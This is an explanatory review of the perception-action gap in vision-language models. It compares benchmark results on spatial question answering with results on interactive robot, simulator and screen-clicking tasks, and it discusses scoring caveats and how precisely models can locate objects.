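# The perception-action gap in vision-language models: why strong reasoning does not yield sustained competent behaviour in interactive settings

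## How a vision-language model acts, and what the gap is

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about a room from a picture of it. Researchers also connect them to robots, simulated houses and video games, where the text is carried out as commands. In those settings, the models have done worse than their answers would suggest. The perception-action gap is the difference between what a model answers correctly about a situation and what it achieves in it. For example, a model can name every object on a kitchen table and list the steps for clearing it in order, but still drop a plate when it controls a robot doing the task.

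### From image to text

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, divides the usual design into a visual encoder, a language model and a link between them. The encoder typically cuts the image into small squares, such as 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers). Further layers exchange information between the vectors, so that each one represents both local detail and something about the whole image. The link is often a small network called the projector. In the notation of *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder turns an image $\mathbf{I}$ into visual tokens $\mathbf{X} = \mathcal{E}_v(\mathbf{I})$, and the projector turns those into $\mathbf{Z} = \mathcal{P}(\mathbf{X})$, vectors of the same kind that the language model uses for words.

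From there on the picture is part of the prompt. The language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution

$$p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, \mathbf{Z})$$

that depends on the text so far and on the image. Whatever leaves a VLM is therefore text. When a task calls for a place in an image, the model writes coordinates. When it calls for a movement, the model writes numbers, a named command or a short program. An ordinary camera image carries no distances either, so the model has to infer how far away the plate stands.

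A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from the same design, but is trained further on robot data to turn images and an instruction directly into robot motions. Google researchers built the first one, RT-2, in 2023. They trained an existing vision-language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations until it produced positions and rotations for the gripper, according to *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026). *Pure Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical design, in which the sequence begins with the image and the instruction, followed by tokens for the robot's own state. The model then generates action tokens the way a language model generates words. The perception-action gap mainly concerns VLMs without this training. VLAs are relevant as competitors to those VLMs and as tools that a VLM can supervise.

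### The interaction loop

A VLM on its own produces one reply to one prompt. Software called a harness turns it into an agent. The harness puts a camera image, the instruction and a list of permitted commands into a prompt, reads the command from the VLM's reply, passes it to the robot or simulator, and sends the next image back to the VLM.

The harness also sets the action interface, the form in which the model issues its actions, so every score in this field reflects both the model and its harness. These interfaces differ widely. *SpatialWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lets models write high-level commands such as Move, Rotate, Pick and EndTask, which the harness translates for eight simulators. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tests interfaces ranging from setting motor torques, through writing controller code, to steering a pretrained policy, a separate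 network that turns simple commands into coordinated joint movements. Some harnesses also supply memory. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practises a task five times, then attempts it in ten scored episodes, each running from the first observation to success, failure or the step limit. Only the notes and code the model wrote during practice carry over to the scored episodes.

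Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisGym*, a set of 17 interactive environments, write the history that a model receives at step $t$ as

$$H_t = \left(I, \{(o_\tau, a_\tau, f_\tau)\}_{\tau < t}\right)$$

where $I$ is the instruction, $o$ an observation (an image), $a$ an action and $f$ the environment's feedback in words, such as "executed" or "out of bounds". The model outputs the next action $a_t$, the environment carries it out, and another triple joins the history. The episode ends when the model issues a stop command or uses up its steps, 20 or 30 in these tests. By the twentieth step the history holds nineteen earlier rounds, and many of those images show a scene that no longer exists.

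The formula leaves out the world itself. Gao and colleagues put it in by treating each task as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting without full information:

$$s_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim \Omega(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the environment. An action changes the state according to $\mathcal{T}$, and the agent then receives only an observation of the new state, produced by $\Omega$. Partial observability means that the observation omits things that matter, such as whatever is behind the camera or inside a closed cupboard. For example, a maze is fully observable when drawn from above but only partially observable from inside. An agent inside the maze needs a belief state, which is a running estimate of where it and other things are. A VLM has to reconstruct that estimate from the history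 and any notes the harness keeps.

Whether a model completes a physical task can depend on what its cameras show. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a large study of a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, tested whether the model could put a flower into a vase using a real robot. With one arm, the only close-up camera was on the gripper holding the stem, the mouth of the vase never came into view, and the attempt failed. On a two-armed robot, the model moved the free arm until its camera pointed at the mouth of the vase, then inserted the flower.

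An agent acts in a closed loop when it observes the result of each step and can change course, and in an open loop when it fixes the whole sequence of actions beforehand. Berman and colleagues tested both with a four-legged robot. In the open-loop task, they took the camera away, gave the model a map of an L-shaped hallway and asked for every command in advance. In one of the closed-loop tasks, the robot patrolled four waypoints while its commands contained a hidden, growing error that an agent can discover only by looking. Practical systems often fall between the two, issuing a few movements before the next image arrives.

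Simulators usually pause while the model generates text, which fits the formulas above. A physical robot's surroundings keep changing, so a slow model's last image may be out of date by the time it answers.

### Putting a plate in a rack

Artificial Analysis set a simulated humanoid ten tasks, one of which was to move a dish from a table into a dishwasher rack. The task is complete when the dish rests in the rack and the hands are clear of it. The plan is short: go to the table, grip the dish by its rim, carry it to the dishwasher, lower it into a free slot and let go. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of that test uses the example of making tea and calls ordering the steps "the easy part".

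A model can propose a sensible first step and still fail. In a test item published by the Stanford AIMS Lab, a robot had to move a strawberry from one counter to another. Qwen-VL-Max wrote that neither the strawberry nor the counter was in view, so the robot should first go to the counter where the strawberry might be, but this answer was marked incorrect.

The plate makes five demands on an agent, and the plan in words meets none of them.

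The agent has to locate the plate, its rim and a free slot. Linking a description to an exact place in an image or a room is called visual grounding. "The plate is to the left of the mug" can correctly answer a question, but a gripper needs the rim's position to within about a centimetre. Objects also go out of view as the robot turns, and Wang and colleagues recorded agents that failed to respond when the target had left the frame.

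The agent has to track what it cannot currently see. On the way to the dishwasher, the robot can no longer see the table behind it, and the agent must still know whether the dishwasher door is open and which slots earlier dishes fill. The GPT-6-Astra study describes the model working on the current step and losing track of other changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator open.

The model has to predict what an action will do before taking it. A plate released at a slight angle, for example, may settle between the prongs or roll out. Researchers call this predictive ability a world model. In one simulated episode of the same study, GPT-6-Astra had already stored a laptop and hung a pair of headphones on their stand. It then went back to adjust one earcup and accidentally pulled the headphones off.

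To move a robot, a vision-language model has to turn a phrase like "grip the rim" into numbers. Even the fairly easy interface that Berman and colleagues used for a robot arm requires seven numbers at every step: three for the shift of the hand, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. A lower-level interface controls the joints directly, and the humanoid has 29 of them. The models in their tests mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but the same models could finish real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

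The agent also has to correct failures as they happen. If a plate slips and the agent goes on to the next step of its plan, it will lower an empty hand into the rack. To correct a failure, the agent has to notice it, and a camera image can mislead. GPT-6-Astra saw a mug's handle overlap a peg in one camera view and took this as evidence that the mug was hanging there, but the mug ended up on the table. The failure also has to be recoverable. In another episode, a cup tipped over and spilled. The model righted the cup and poured again, but the liquid on the table had already ruined the attempt.

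### What counts as the gap

In *SpatialAct*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call the shortfall a "reasoning-to-action gap" and give the clearest account of how reasoning differs from acting. Most tests of spatial ability treat the model as an observer whose answers don't change the scene, whereas an agent's output changes the scene it must reason about next.

Their own test removes motor skill from the comparison. The model repairs a faulty room or street layout with commands to move, rotate or scale objects, and receives fresh views after every turn. The gap remained, so poor motor skill cannot fully explain it. The best of seven models scored around 80 percent on several basic spatial abilities but fully repaired only about one scene in five.

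*Spatial-Interactor* (2026) reviews recent tests of this kind and places the gap between recognising spatial relations in single images and keeping a coherent picture of the space throughout an interaction. Planning failures do not explain the whole gap either. In *Lost on Campus* (2026), a test of outdoor navigation, written spatial directions helped agents only to a limited extent, and agents had trouble following a route even when they had the complete route available.

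Even a model with no special weakness in acting should be expected to score lower on interactive tasks than on questions. Each question is scored separately, and the model can sometimes guess correctly among four options, whereas an episode usually counts as a success only if every necessary step worked. The gap is more informative when it is larger than this difference in scoring would explain, or when it shrinks after experimenters change one thing and leave the rest alone.

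Researchers have proposed several explanations, which do not exclude one another:

- Visual localisation is poor, so that sound reasoning starts from wrong positions.
- The belief state is unstable and comes apart as the model's own actions change the scene, which is how Liu and colleagues read their results.
- The world model is weak; Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, counts a lack of causal and physical understanding among the standard objections to letting language models control robots.
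- The action interface is unsuitable, and a capable model has to express its decisions in a form, such as joint angles, that fits it badly.
- Correction is missing: the agent does not check what its action did, or cannot find its way back to a state from which the task can still succeed.
- Training is missing, because the models have learned too little from acting and exploring; Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* proposes exploration as the main bottleneck in a set of block-building tasks.

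### From Moravec's observation to the robots of 2026

The worry predates vision-language models. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to bring computers to adult level at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which has had far longer to refine perception and movement than abstract thought. Abilities that feel effortless to people may therefore be harder to build. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the observation predicts anything, and thinks it reflects which problems AI researchers have found worth working on.

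Early work with language models seemed to support Moravec's view. In April 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, while other software handled the movements. According to Williams, the movements were a bigger bottleneck than the planning.

Tests of whole agents followed. In 2024 Meta released PARTNR, which *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a benchmark for robots that coordinate indoors with the help of language models. Collections of video games such as VideoGameBench and LMGame-Bench came in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, agents in this generation of game, computer and robot tests showed low success rates, brittle visual grounding and weak generalisation. Tom's Guide's *Office robot fails a simple task* reported similar results from a 2025 trial, in which the language models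 coped with high-level decisions but had trouble operating the robot, and some robots fell down stairs. In August 2025 Anthropic tested how much its model Claude could help employees who were not robotics experts to work with a robot dog. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that the team with access to Claude substantially outperformed the team that had only the internet to help it.

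General models of late 2026 do much better than earlier ones, and the size of the gap now depends on the task. Isola says researchers used to keep language models to planning on the grounds that they were slow and had poor spatial sense and weak physical understanding. He thinks these limits are "starting to melt away", though he still rates dedicated robot systems well above language models. Progress was uneven in the humanoid test of November 2026. The best model succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, but the models got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at the dishwasher task.

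## Comparing what models answer with what they achieve

Claims about the perception-action gap often rest on comparing scores from a question-answering test with scores from a separate test of actions. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the tests differ in their scenes, their difficulty and sometimes the models tested. In 2026, several groups tested answering and acting in the same setting. They found that models describe situations much better than they handle them, although part of the difference comes from how researchers score answers and actions.

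### Repairing a layout

SpatialAct, a test published by Liu and colleagues in May 2026, has three levels. At the first, models answer questions on five basic spatial abilities. Some questions only require looking, such as which numbered object is closest to the cabinet. Others require predicting the effect of an action, such as whether moving building 1 six metres west would make it hit building 6. At the second, models identify what is wrong with a scene or choose one action that would fix it.

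The third level is the repair task itself. Liu and colleagues took clean layouts of rooms and city blocks and added errors: objects that overlap, cross a wall or road, or face the wrong way. On each turn the model sees the scene from above and from an angle, and types a command with a direction and a distance, an angle or a scale. The episode ends when the model declares the scene fixed, or after 30 turns. Two measures summarise the result:

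$$\text{repair rate} = \frac{E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{after}}}{E_{\text{before}}}, \qquad \text{scene success rate} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbb{I}\left(E^{s}_{\text{after}} = 0\right)$$

Here $E$ is the number of errors in a scene, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of scenes, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if no error remains and 0 otherwise. The repair rate gives credit for partial work and is negative when a model creates more errors than it removes.

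| | Average of five basic abilities | Single-step repair | Repair rate | Scene success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.8% | 72.1% | 41.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.8% | 66.4% | 20.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.6% | 59.5% | 8.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49.0% | 34.3% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.6% | 36.8% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 64.3% | 45.2% | −1.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.9% | 44.2% | −9.9% | 1.6% |
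| Humans | – | – | 91.1% | 76.3% |

A good score on questions about basic abilities is a poor guide to how well a model will repair errors in a scene. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 63% and 84% on the individual abilities. GPT-5.4 had the same average score but repaired only half as many errors as Gemini. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered two thirds of the questions correctly, but its changes made the scenes worse.

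Even for Gemini, only 29% of turns reduced the number of errors. The models corrected wrong orientations most easily and conflicts with walls and roads least easily. Fixing a conflict often means moving several objects, and one bad move can cause a new collision. In indoor scenes, repair rates also fell as the number of initial errors rose.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models cannot keep a consistent picture of the scene across turns. Their results fit that explanation, but the repair task also differs from the single-step questions in other ways, any of which could lower the score. It has more errors per scene, requires exact numbers, and leaves the model to decide when to stop.

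Liu and colleagues define the premature stop rate as the share of scenes that still contain errors at the end, whether the model stopped or ran out of turns. That would make the rate one minus the scene success rate, or 79.4% for Gemini, but their results table gives 56.6%. One of the paper's figure captions describes a narrower measure that counts only scenes where the model chose to stop, and the table probably uses something similar. If so, Gemini stopped too early in about 57% of scenes and ran out of turns in about 23%.

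### Correct answers after failed tasks

*Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) makes the comparison with a simulated robot. Its benchmark, WorldLeague, which appeared in November 2026, has 60 tasks set in homes, shops, offices and schools. Twenty-two mainly require the robot to find its way or find an object, for example by visiting six rooms in a set order. Another 24 require it to rearrange things, such as turning a cutting board to fit a narrow slot. The scene changes in the other 14. For example, the robot may clear a work area, deliver an apple, and then find the area blocked again.

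The comparison covered eight VLMs, three VLAs and two world-action models, which predict future camera images together with the robot's movements. The VLMs sent a two-armed mobile robot commands such as "raise the arm by 8 centimetres", "grasp" and "release". A controller carried out each motion and reported whether the motion had finished or stopped early. Two of the VLMs, Gemini-Decision-1 and Jev, chose commands from a fixed list instead of writing them.

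A task has $m$ requirements, and the robot earns credit $p_j$ between 0 and 1 for each. The Interactive Score is the average on a scale of 100:

$$I = \frac{100}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j$$

Full success is stricter, because a system must meet every requirement and every constraint, such as leaving certain objects undisturbed. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with a mean score of 28.6 and 13 completed tasks. One of the 13 hardly counts, because its goal was already met at the start and all eight VLMs passed it. Fable completed 12 of the other 59 tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol eight and GPT-6-Astra seven. No system earned any credit on 27 of the 59, although Zhou and colleagues had checked with reference runs that every task was possible.

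After each episode, the VLM answered questions about the initial scene, the final state or what had happened in between. It had seen the questions beforehand in its instructions. It answered them all correctly in 347 of the 480 VLM episodes, but in 249 of those 347 (72%) it had earned no credit for the task.

That figure means little without the other episodes. Across all 480, the share with zero credit was 76.3%, or 366 episodes. Subtracting the 249 leaves 117 zeros among the 133 episodes with at least one wrong answer, which is 88%. Put the other way round, models earned some credit in 28% of the episodes they described correctly and in 12% of the rest. The same subtraction works for each model:

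| | Tasks completed (of 60) | Zero credit, all answers right | Zero credit, an answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 13 | 22 of 43 (51%) | 13 of 17 (76%) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 9 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| GPT-6-Astra | 8 | 29 of 47 (62%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5 | 28 of 39 (72%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2 | 36 of 45 (80%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2 | 36 of 42 (86%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
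| Gemini-Decision-1 | 1 | 30 of 38 (79%) | 22 of 22 (100%) |
| Jev-1.14.0 | 1 | 38 of 43 (88%) | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| All eight | 41 | 249 of 347 (72%) | 117 of 133 (88%) |

Attempts with correct descriptions had somewhat better results, but most still achieved nothing. This difference appears in seven of the eight models, so it does not arise merely because stronger models both answer and act better. It could still arise because some tasks are easier both to answer correctly and to carry out.

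The questions also tested the models only lightly. There were 73 questions for 60 tasks, so getting "every answer right" on a task usually meant getting one answer right. Models sometimes answered correctly by reporting failure. On one task, for example, GPT-6.1-Sol correctly answered that no object had completed a valid trial. Qwen3.8-27B produced no valid command in 70% of its decisions but scored 96% on questions about the final state, which is easier to describe when little has moved. Sol, by contrast, built a stable tower of three objects but then gave the wrong answer about which stacking order was most stable.

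When the question is asked also matters, because a model may learn the answer only while it acts. On 12 tasks, Zhou and colleagues asked Sol the question before its first action and again at the end. Sol answered correctly on six tasks at the start and ten at the end. It completed three of the six tasks it had answered correctly at the start, and two of the other six. Twelve tasks are too few to show how much knowing the answer early helps.

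### Sound plans that fail

Each of the 35 simulated tasks in *IMBench* (Maurya, Jain and colleagues, 2026) contains a physical obstacle that the model has to work out. For example, a gripper cannot pick up a thin plate lying flat on a table, but it can slide the plate to the edge and grip it there. The paper divides the path from answer to action into three stages. The model first explains the obstacle, then proposes a plan, then carries out the task using camera images and force readings.

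GPT-5.5 scored 74.1% on explaining the obstacles and 69.5% on plans, but completed the task in 11.3% of attempts. When the researchers also supplied the exact positions of the objects, the success rate rose only to 18.8%. The model did best at toppling a row of dominoes, where an imprecise push is good enough. It never succeeded on tasks that required precise alignment, timing, tools or balance.

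These percentages are not strictly comparable. Execution cost about $1,800 for one full run, so Maurya and colleagues tested it on only 16 of the 35 tasks and with one model. The planning average also doesn't show that scores on some tasks dropped sharply before any movement began. In a task about catching a sliding object, models scored 88% to 95% on explaining the problem, but most then left the necessary timing and tracking out of their plans and scored zero.

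*HumanCLAW* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) removed clumsy movement as an explanation for such failures by separating a model's choice of what a simulated body should do next from the balance and motor errors of carrying it out. Models could recognise the target but still failed, losing track of where their body was, whether it had reached the goal and whether it had hit an obstacle.

### Whether better answers go with better actions

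Across the seven models in SpatialAct, single-step repair correlated strongly with the repair rate over many turns (r = 0.82) and somewhat less with the scene success rate (r = 0.69). These estimates are rough because they come from only seven models, but all five basic abilities also correlated positively with repair.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*, put spatial questions to VLMs and trained VLAs to act on the same objects and relations, then compared the results across tasks rather than across models. On 14 manipulation tasks, the VLAs tended to do better where the VLMs answered better, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.71 depending on the VLA. On ten navigation tasks, accuracy on questions about direction showed little relation to success. Because different models did the answering and the acting, the manipulation correlations may mostly reflect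 that some tasks are harder for all models.

Chen and colleagues also show that success in acting can overstate understanding. The basic VLA scored 41.6% on new scenes, but 16.1% when they kept a scene from training and asked for a different object. The VLA had partly learned what to do in a familiar layout regardless of the instruction.

### Two suites that score only actions

Two further collections of tests do not pair actions with questions, but they allow researchers to change one condition at a time.

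VisGym, which Wang and colleagues released in January 2026, contains jigsaws, matchstick puzzles, mazes, sliding blocks, rotation tasks and two tasks with a simulated robot arm. The researchers tested 12 VLMs on 70 episodes per task at each difficulty setting. An episode succeeds only if the model issues the stop command when the goal is met. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in 46.6% of easy episodes and 26.0% of hard ones. For most models, successful episodes typically lasted three to five steps. Recurring failures included repeating one action, ignoring feedback about illegal moves and stopping before reaching the goal. The environments also let the researchers vary the history, the feedback and the form of the observations.

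In the July 2026 Embody suite, Berman and colleagues had twelve models control simple balancing devices, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and an arm through the interfaces described earlier. The composite score, which is not a success rate, averages normalised results across robot bodies and tasks, excluding navigation with a pretrained walking policy. It rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. When models moved the arm directly, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of trials. In the separate navigation suite, Mythos Preview scored at most 54 out of 100.

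One navigation task comes close to the comparison in WorldLeague. The robot explores a walled arena, and the model then answers questions about the arena's layout from memory. The answers depend on what the model chose to look at, so the task does not measure answering separately from acting.

### Objections to the comparison

Guessing inflates scores on multiple-choice questions. If a model knows a share $c$ of the answers and guesses among $k$ options on the rest, its expected score $p$ and its real knowledge are related by

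$$p = c + \frac{1-c}{k}, \qquad c = \frac{kp-1}{k-1}$$

GPT-6-Astra scored 82.1% on Chen and colleagues' four-option questions about single images. Correcting for random guessing lowers this to about 76%. The same correction would reduce Gemini's 72% on single-step repair in SpatialAct to 63%, if every question had four options. That is still well above its repair rate of 41%. Guessing also cannot explain the drop in IMBench, where models wrote free-form answers and people graded them.

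All-or-nothing scoring has a larger effect. If a model fixes each error in a room independently with probability $q$, it will fix a share $q$ of all errors on average, but it will fix all $n$ errors in a room only with probability $q^n$. With Gemini's single-step score of 0.72 as $q$ and five errors, $q^n$ is 19%, close to its measured scene success rate of 21%. The scene success rate alone is therefore weak evidence of a gap. The repair rate is better evidence, because under the same assumption it should have stayed near 72%.

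Partial credit solves this problem only if a task has enough parts. The WorldLeague evaluator checked 1,669 requirements in 775 episodes, or about two per episode. An episode can therefore score zero even if the model did much of the work, such as finding an object and carrying it most of the way. Some requirements were also too easy to meet. In three tasks involving mirrors, the chosen object met the destination requirement in all 24 VLM episodes, but only one of those episodes met the other requirements.

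Step limits stop some attempts that might have succeeded. Of the 439 unsuccessful VLM episodes in WorldLeague, 201 ended because the model ran out of decisions and 238 ended because it declared the task finished. Kimi-K3.1-Pro ran out most often, in 51 of its 60 episodes, followed by GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra with 43 each. It is unclear how many of the 201 would have succeeded with a longer limit, since 170 of them had earned nothing by then. In SpatialAct, running out of turns probably accounts for less than a third of Gemini's failures. Larger context windows led Kimi-K2.5 to take more turns there, but it repaired hardly any more errors.

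Thinking time can also count against a model. SpatialAct waits for the model's command, but WorldLeague keeps running while the model thinks. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator when models controlled legged robots directly or by writing code, but left it running when they controlled the arm.

The comparison with humans on SpatialAct is not entirely fair, because the humans and the models used different interfaces. The seven human testers worked in a 3D editor, where they could drag objects into place, type exact positions and inspect the scene from any angle. The models saw two fixed views and had to express every change as a number. Part of the 50-point difference in repair rate may therefore come from the editor.

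Mayer, Ballout and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test in *iVISPAR*, using a sliding puzzle made of coloured shapes. Thirty people typed the same commands as the models, such as "move blue sphere right". People still did better than the models in the 3D version, where the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 29% of puzzles. It solved 90% when it saw the board as a flat 2D image, so it had more trouble reading the 3D picture than planning the moves. All these models are now old, and no comparable human test exists for SpatialAct.

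Questions usually come with a suitable picture, but an agent has to obtain one. In *ESI-Bench* (2026), which supplied the scenes for 47 of the WorldLeague tasks, agents must move around and handle objects before they answer. It attributes most failures to poor choices of action, which led to poor views and then to further errors, rather than to weak perception. A model that answers well from a photograph may therefore fail at an interactive task because it never gets an equally good view. This explanation applies less to SpatialAct, where the model receives both views of the whole scene every turn.

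Finally, the questions may leave out what the action depends on. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, give a way to check this without running any model. Take a group of situations $S$ in which the correct answers to all the questions are the same, and let $G(s)$ be the set of correct next actions in situation $s$. The questions cover enough only if

$$\bigcap_{s \in S} G(s) \neq \emptyset$$

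that is, if at least one action is correct in every situation in the group. Suppose the questions ask what the robot is holding and whether the dishwasher is open. Two situations can share both answers but need different movements, because a dish blocks the nearest slot in one of them. A model that answers both questions correctly and then moves wrongly may simply lack a fact that nobody asked about. The one or two questions per task in WorldLeague are unlikely to pass this check.

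Li and colleagues also removed the difference in answer format by having models choose both the facts and the next action from lists. The situations were described in text and ranged from household tasks to customer service and coding. GPT-6.1 got every fact right in 94.3% of situations and the action right in 88.4%. This gap is far smaller than the one in the robot tests, which suggests that much of the larger gap comes from images, exact movements and long sequences of steps. The model chose the right action more often when it got every fact right (89.5%) than when it did not (70.1%).

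A gap remained even when the questions covered every fact needed to choose the right action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a study of text grid worlds, likewise attributes some failures to the way models turn available information into actions. Li and colleagues tested this in generated situations where the facts fully determined the right action, using fast models that pick an option without writing out any reasoning. Some of these models could read every fact from the record of events and choose perfectly when given only the facts. When they had to read the facts and choose an action at once, their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points. A short program that combined the models' own answers chose the right action 96% to 100% of the time.

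## Finding objects precisely in an image

The simplest explanation of the gap is that models recognise the objects in an image but cannot locate them precisely. A robot's gripper then closes beside the rim of a plate, or a mouse click lands next to a button. If this explains most of the gap, models should miss targets even in tasks that need no planning, and they should act far better when given exact positions.

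### From patches to coordinates

To save computation, many designs merge the encoder's vectors for neighbouring squares of the image. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for visual grounding whose projector merges every two-by-two block of vectors into one. With squares of 16 pixels, each merged vector would cover 32 by 32 pixels, and a screenshot of 1,024 by 768 pixels would reach the language model as 768 vectors. A 16-pixel icon could fill only a quarter of the area covered by one vector. The language model can find the icon's exact position only if that vector encodes where in the area the icon lies.

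The language model then writes the position as numbers. Some models count pixels from the top left corner. Others use a scale from 0 to 1000 in both directions, whatever the size of the image. In an image $W$ pixels wide and $H$ pixels high, the point $(x, y)$ on that scale corresponds to the pixel

$$(x_{\text{px}},\ y_{\text{px}}) = \left(\frac{x}{1000}\,W,\ \frac{y}{1000}\,H\right)$$

General-purpose models usually write coordinates as ordinary digits. Yu and colleagues instead gave their model 1,000 extra tokens, one for each value from 0 to 999. In both cases the model predicts a coordinate the same way it predicts a word, so it can output a plausible round number instead of the exact one.

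Rounding alone can make a model miss its target. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, one unit of the 0 to 1000 scale is 1.92 pixels, so the scale itself adds an error of at most about one pixel. Ten units are 19.2 pixels, so a model that rounds to the nearest ten can be off by up to 9.6 pixels. That is enough to miss an icon 16 pixels wide, which extends 8 pixels to either side of its centre. If such icons are equally likely to be anywhere on the screen, a model that locates each centre exactly but rounds to the nearest ten will miss one icon in six.

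Researchers usually count a click as correct if it falls inside the target. For a box, the common score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box $B_p$ and the true box $B_g$ share, divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B_p \cap B_g|}{|B_p \cup B_g|}$$

Suppose the target is a square 40 pixels wide, and the model draws a box of the right size but 10 pixels too far right and 10 pixels too low. The boxes share 900 square pixels and together cover 2,300, so the IoU is 0.39. A click at the centre of the predicted box would still hit the target, so an action can succeed despite a low IoU. The IoU is also zero whenever the boxes don't overlap, whether the model missed by a pixel or by half the screen. Some researchers therefore also report the distance between the two centres, which is 14 pixels in this example.

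### A puzzle game played by mouse

The clearest case for the localisation explanation comes from The Incredible Machine 2, an old computer game in which the player builds chain reactions out of balls, seesaws, cats and other parts. Triebel, Menner and Helfenstein (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability*, built a benchmark called VLATIM on it and published it in May 2026. It has five parts. Models name and locate objects, answer questions about their properties, reason about cause and effect, move objects with the mouse, and finally solve whole puzzles. The scores for the first four parts, out of 100, were:

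| | Naming and locating | Object properties | Cause and effect | Moving objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.2 | 78.2 | 46.9 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.0 | 75.5 | 43.9 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 28.5 | 60.9 | 23.8 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 25.5 | 35.6 | 17.4 | 12.9 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 18.9 | 31.4 | 13.9 | 14.8 |

Gemini and GPT-5 mini were the best at reasoning and at naming objects, but the worst at moving them. Their boxes were usually close to the right place but overlapped it poorly, and both models gave coordinates rounded to tens. Triebel and colleagues call these two models "Blind Strategists". Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS, a model trained to operate computer screens, clicked accurately during play but planned badly. The first column doesn't show this contrast because it combines naming with locating, and UI-TARS could return only points, not boxes.

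No model solved a full puzzle, not even those that clicked accurately, so imprecise clicking cannot be the only obstacle. Rounding does not fully explain GPT-5 mini's misses, because it used finer coordinates while playing and still missed.

The evidence is also limited. It comes from six tasks for each kind of mouse manipulation and six full puzzles, and the harness stopped each attempt after ten actions. All five models tested were small or old by late 2026.

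### Locating elements on a screen

Newer models are much better at locating things on screens. In ScreenSpot-Pro, a widely used test, a model has to click a described element in a high-resolution screenshot of professional software. An early version of Claude for computer use hit 17.1% of the targets, according to *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026). A later system, in which GPT-5.5 zoomed in on smaller and smaller parts of the screenshot, reached 87.9%, according to *MHVF* (2026). In September, *GroundingPI* (2026) reported 93.2% for GPT-6-Astra. Depending on the type of software, Astra hit 94% to 99% of text elements and 85% to 96% of icons.

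Locating objects precisely doesn't require a large model or strong reasoning. Across 30 tests that range from screens to crowded photographs, a 4-billion-parameter version of Yu and colleagues' model averaged 72.4%, slightly above Astra's 71.4%. Those averages also show that the high scores on screens do not carry over to every kind of image.

Very fine targets remain difficult even on screens. Sacco, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *PointerBench*, tested models on 1,500 screenshots of spreadsheets, documents and 100 professional applications. Each instruction names a single target, so the model has nothing to plan. Claude Fable 5 came first with an average of 83.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 81.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 77.7%. Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of target:

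| Target | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet cell | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Word in a document | 90.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |
| Icon | 71.1% | 70.5% | 75.3% |
| Single character | 70.4% | 51.9% | 48.1% |
| Cursor position in text | 64.7% | 62.6% | 51.9% |
| Box around a passage or field | 56.0% | 50.7% | 30.6% |

For the boxes in the last row, Sacco and colleagues replaced IoU with two conditions. The predicted box must cover at least 90% of the target, and at least 70% of the predicted box must lie on the target. Fable and Opus most often drew boxes that were too large, while Sol most often cut off part of the target.

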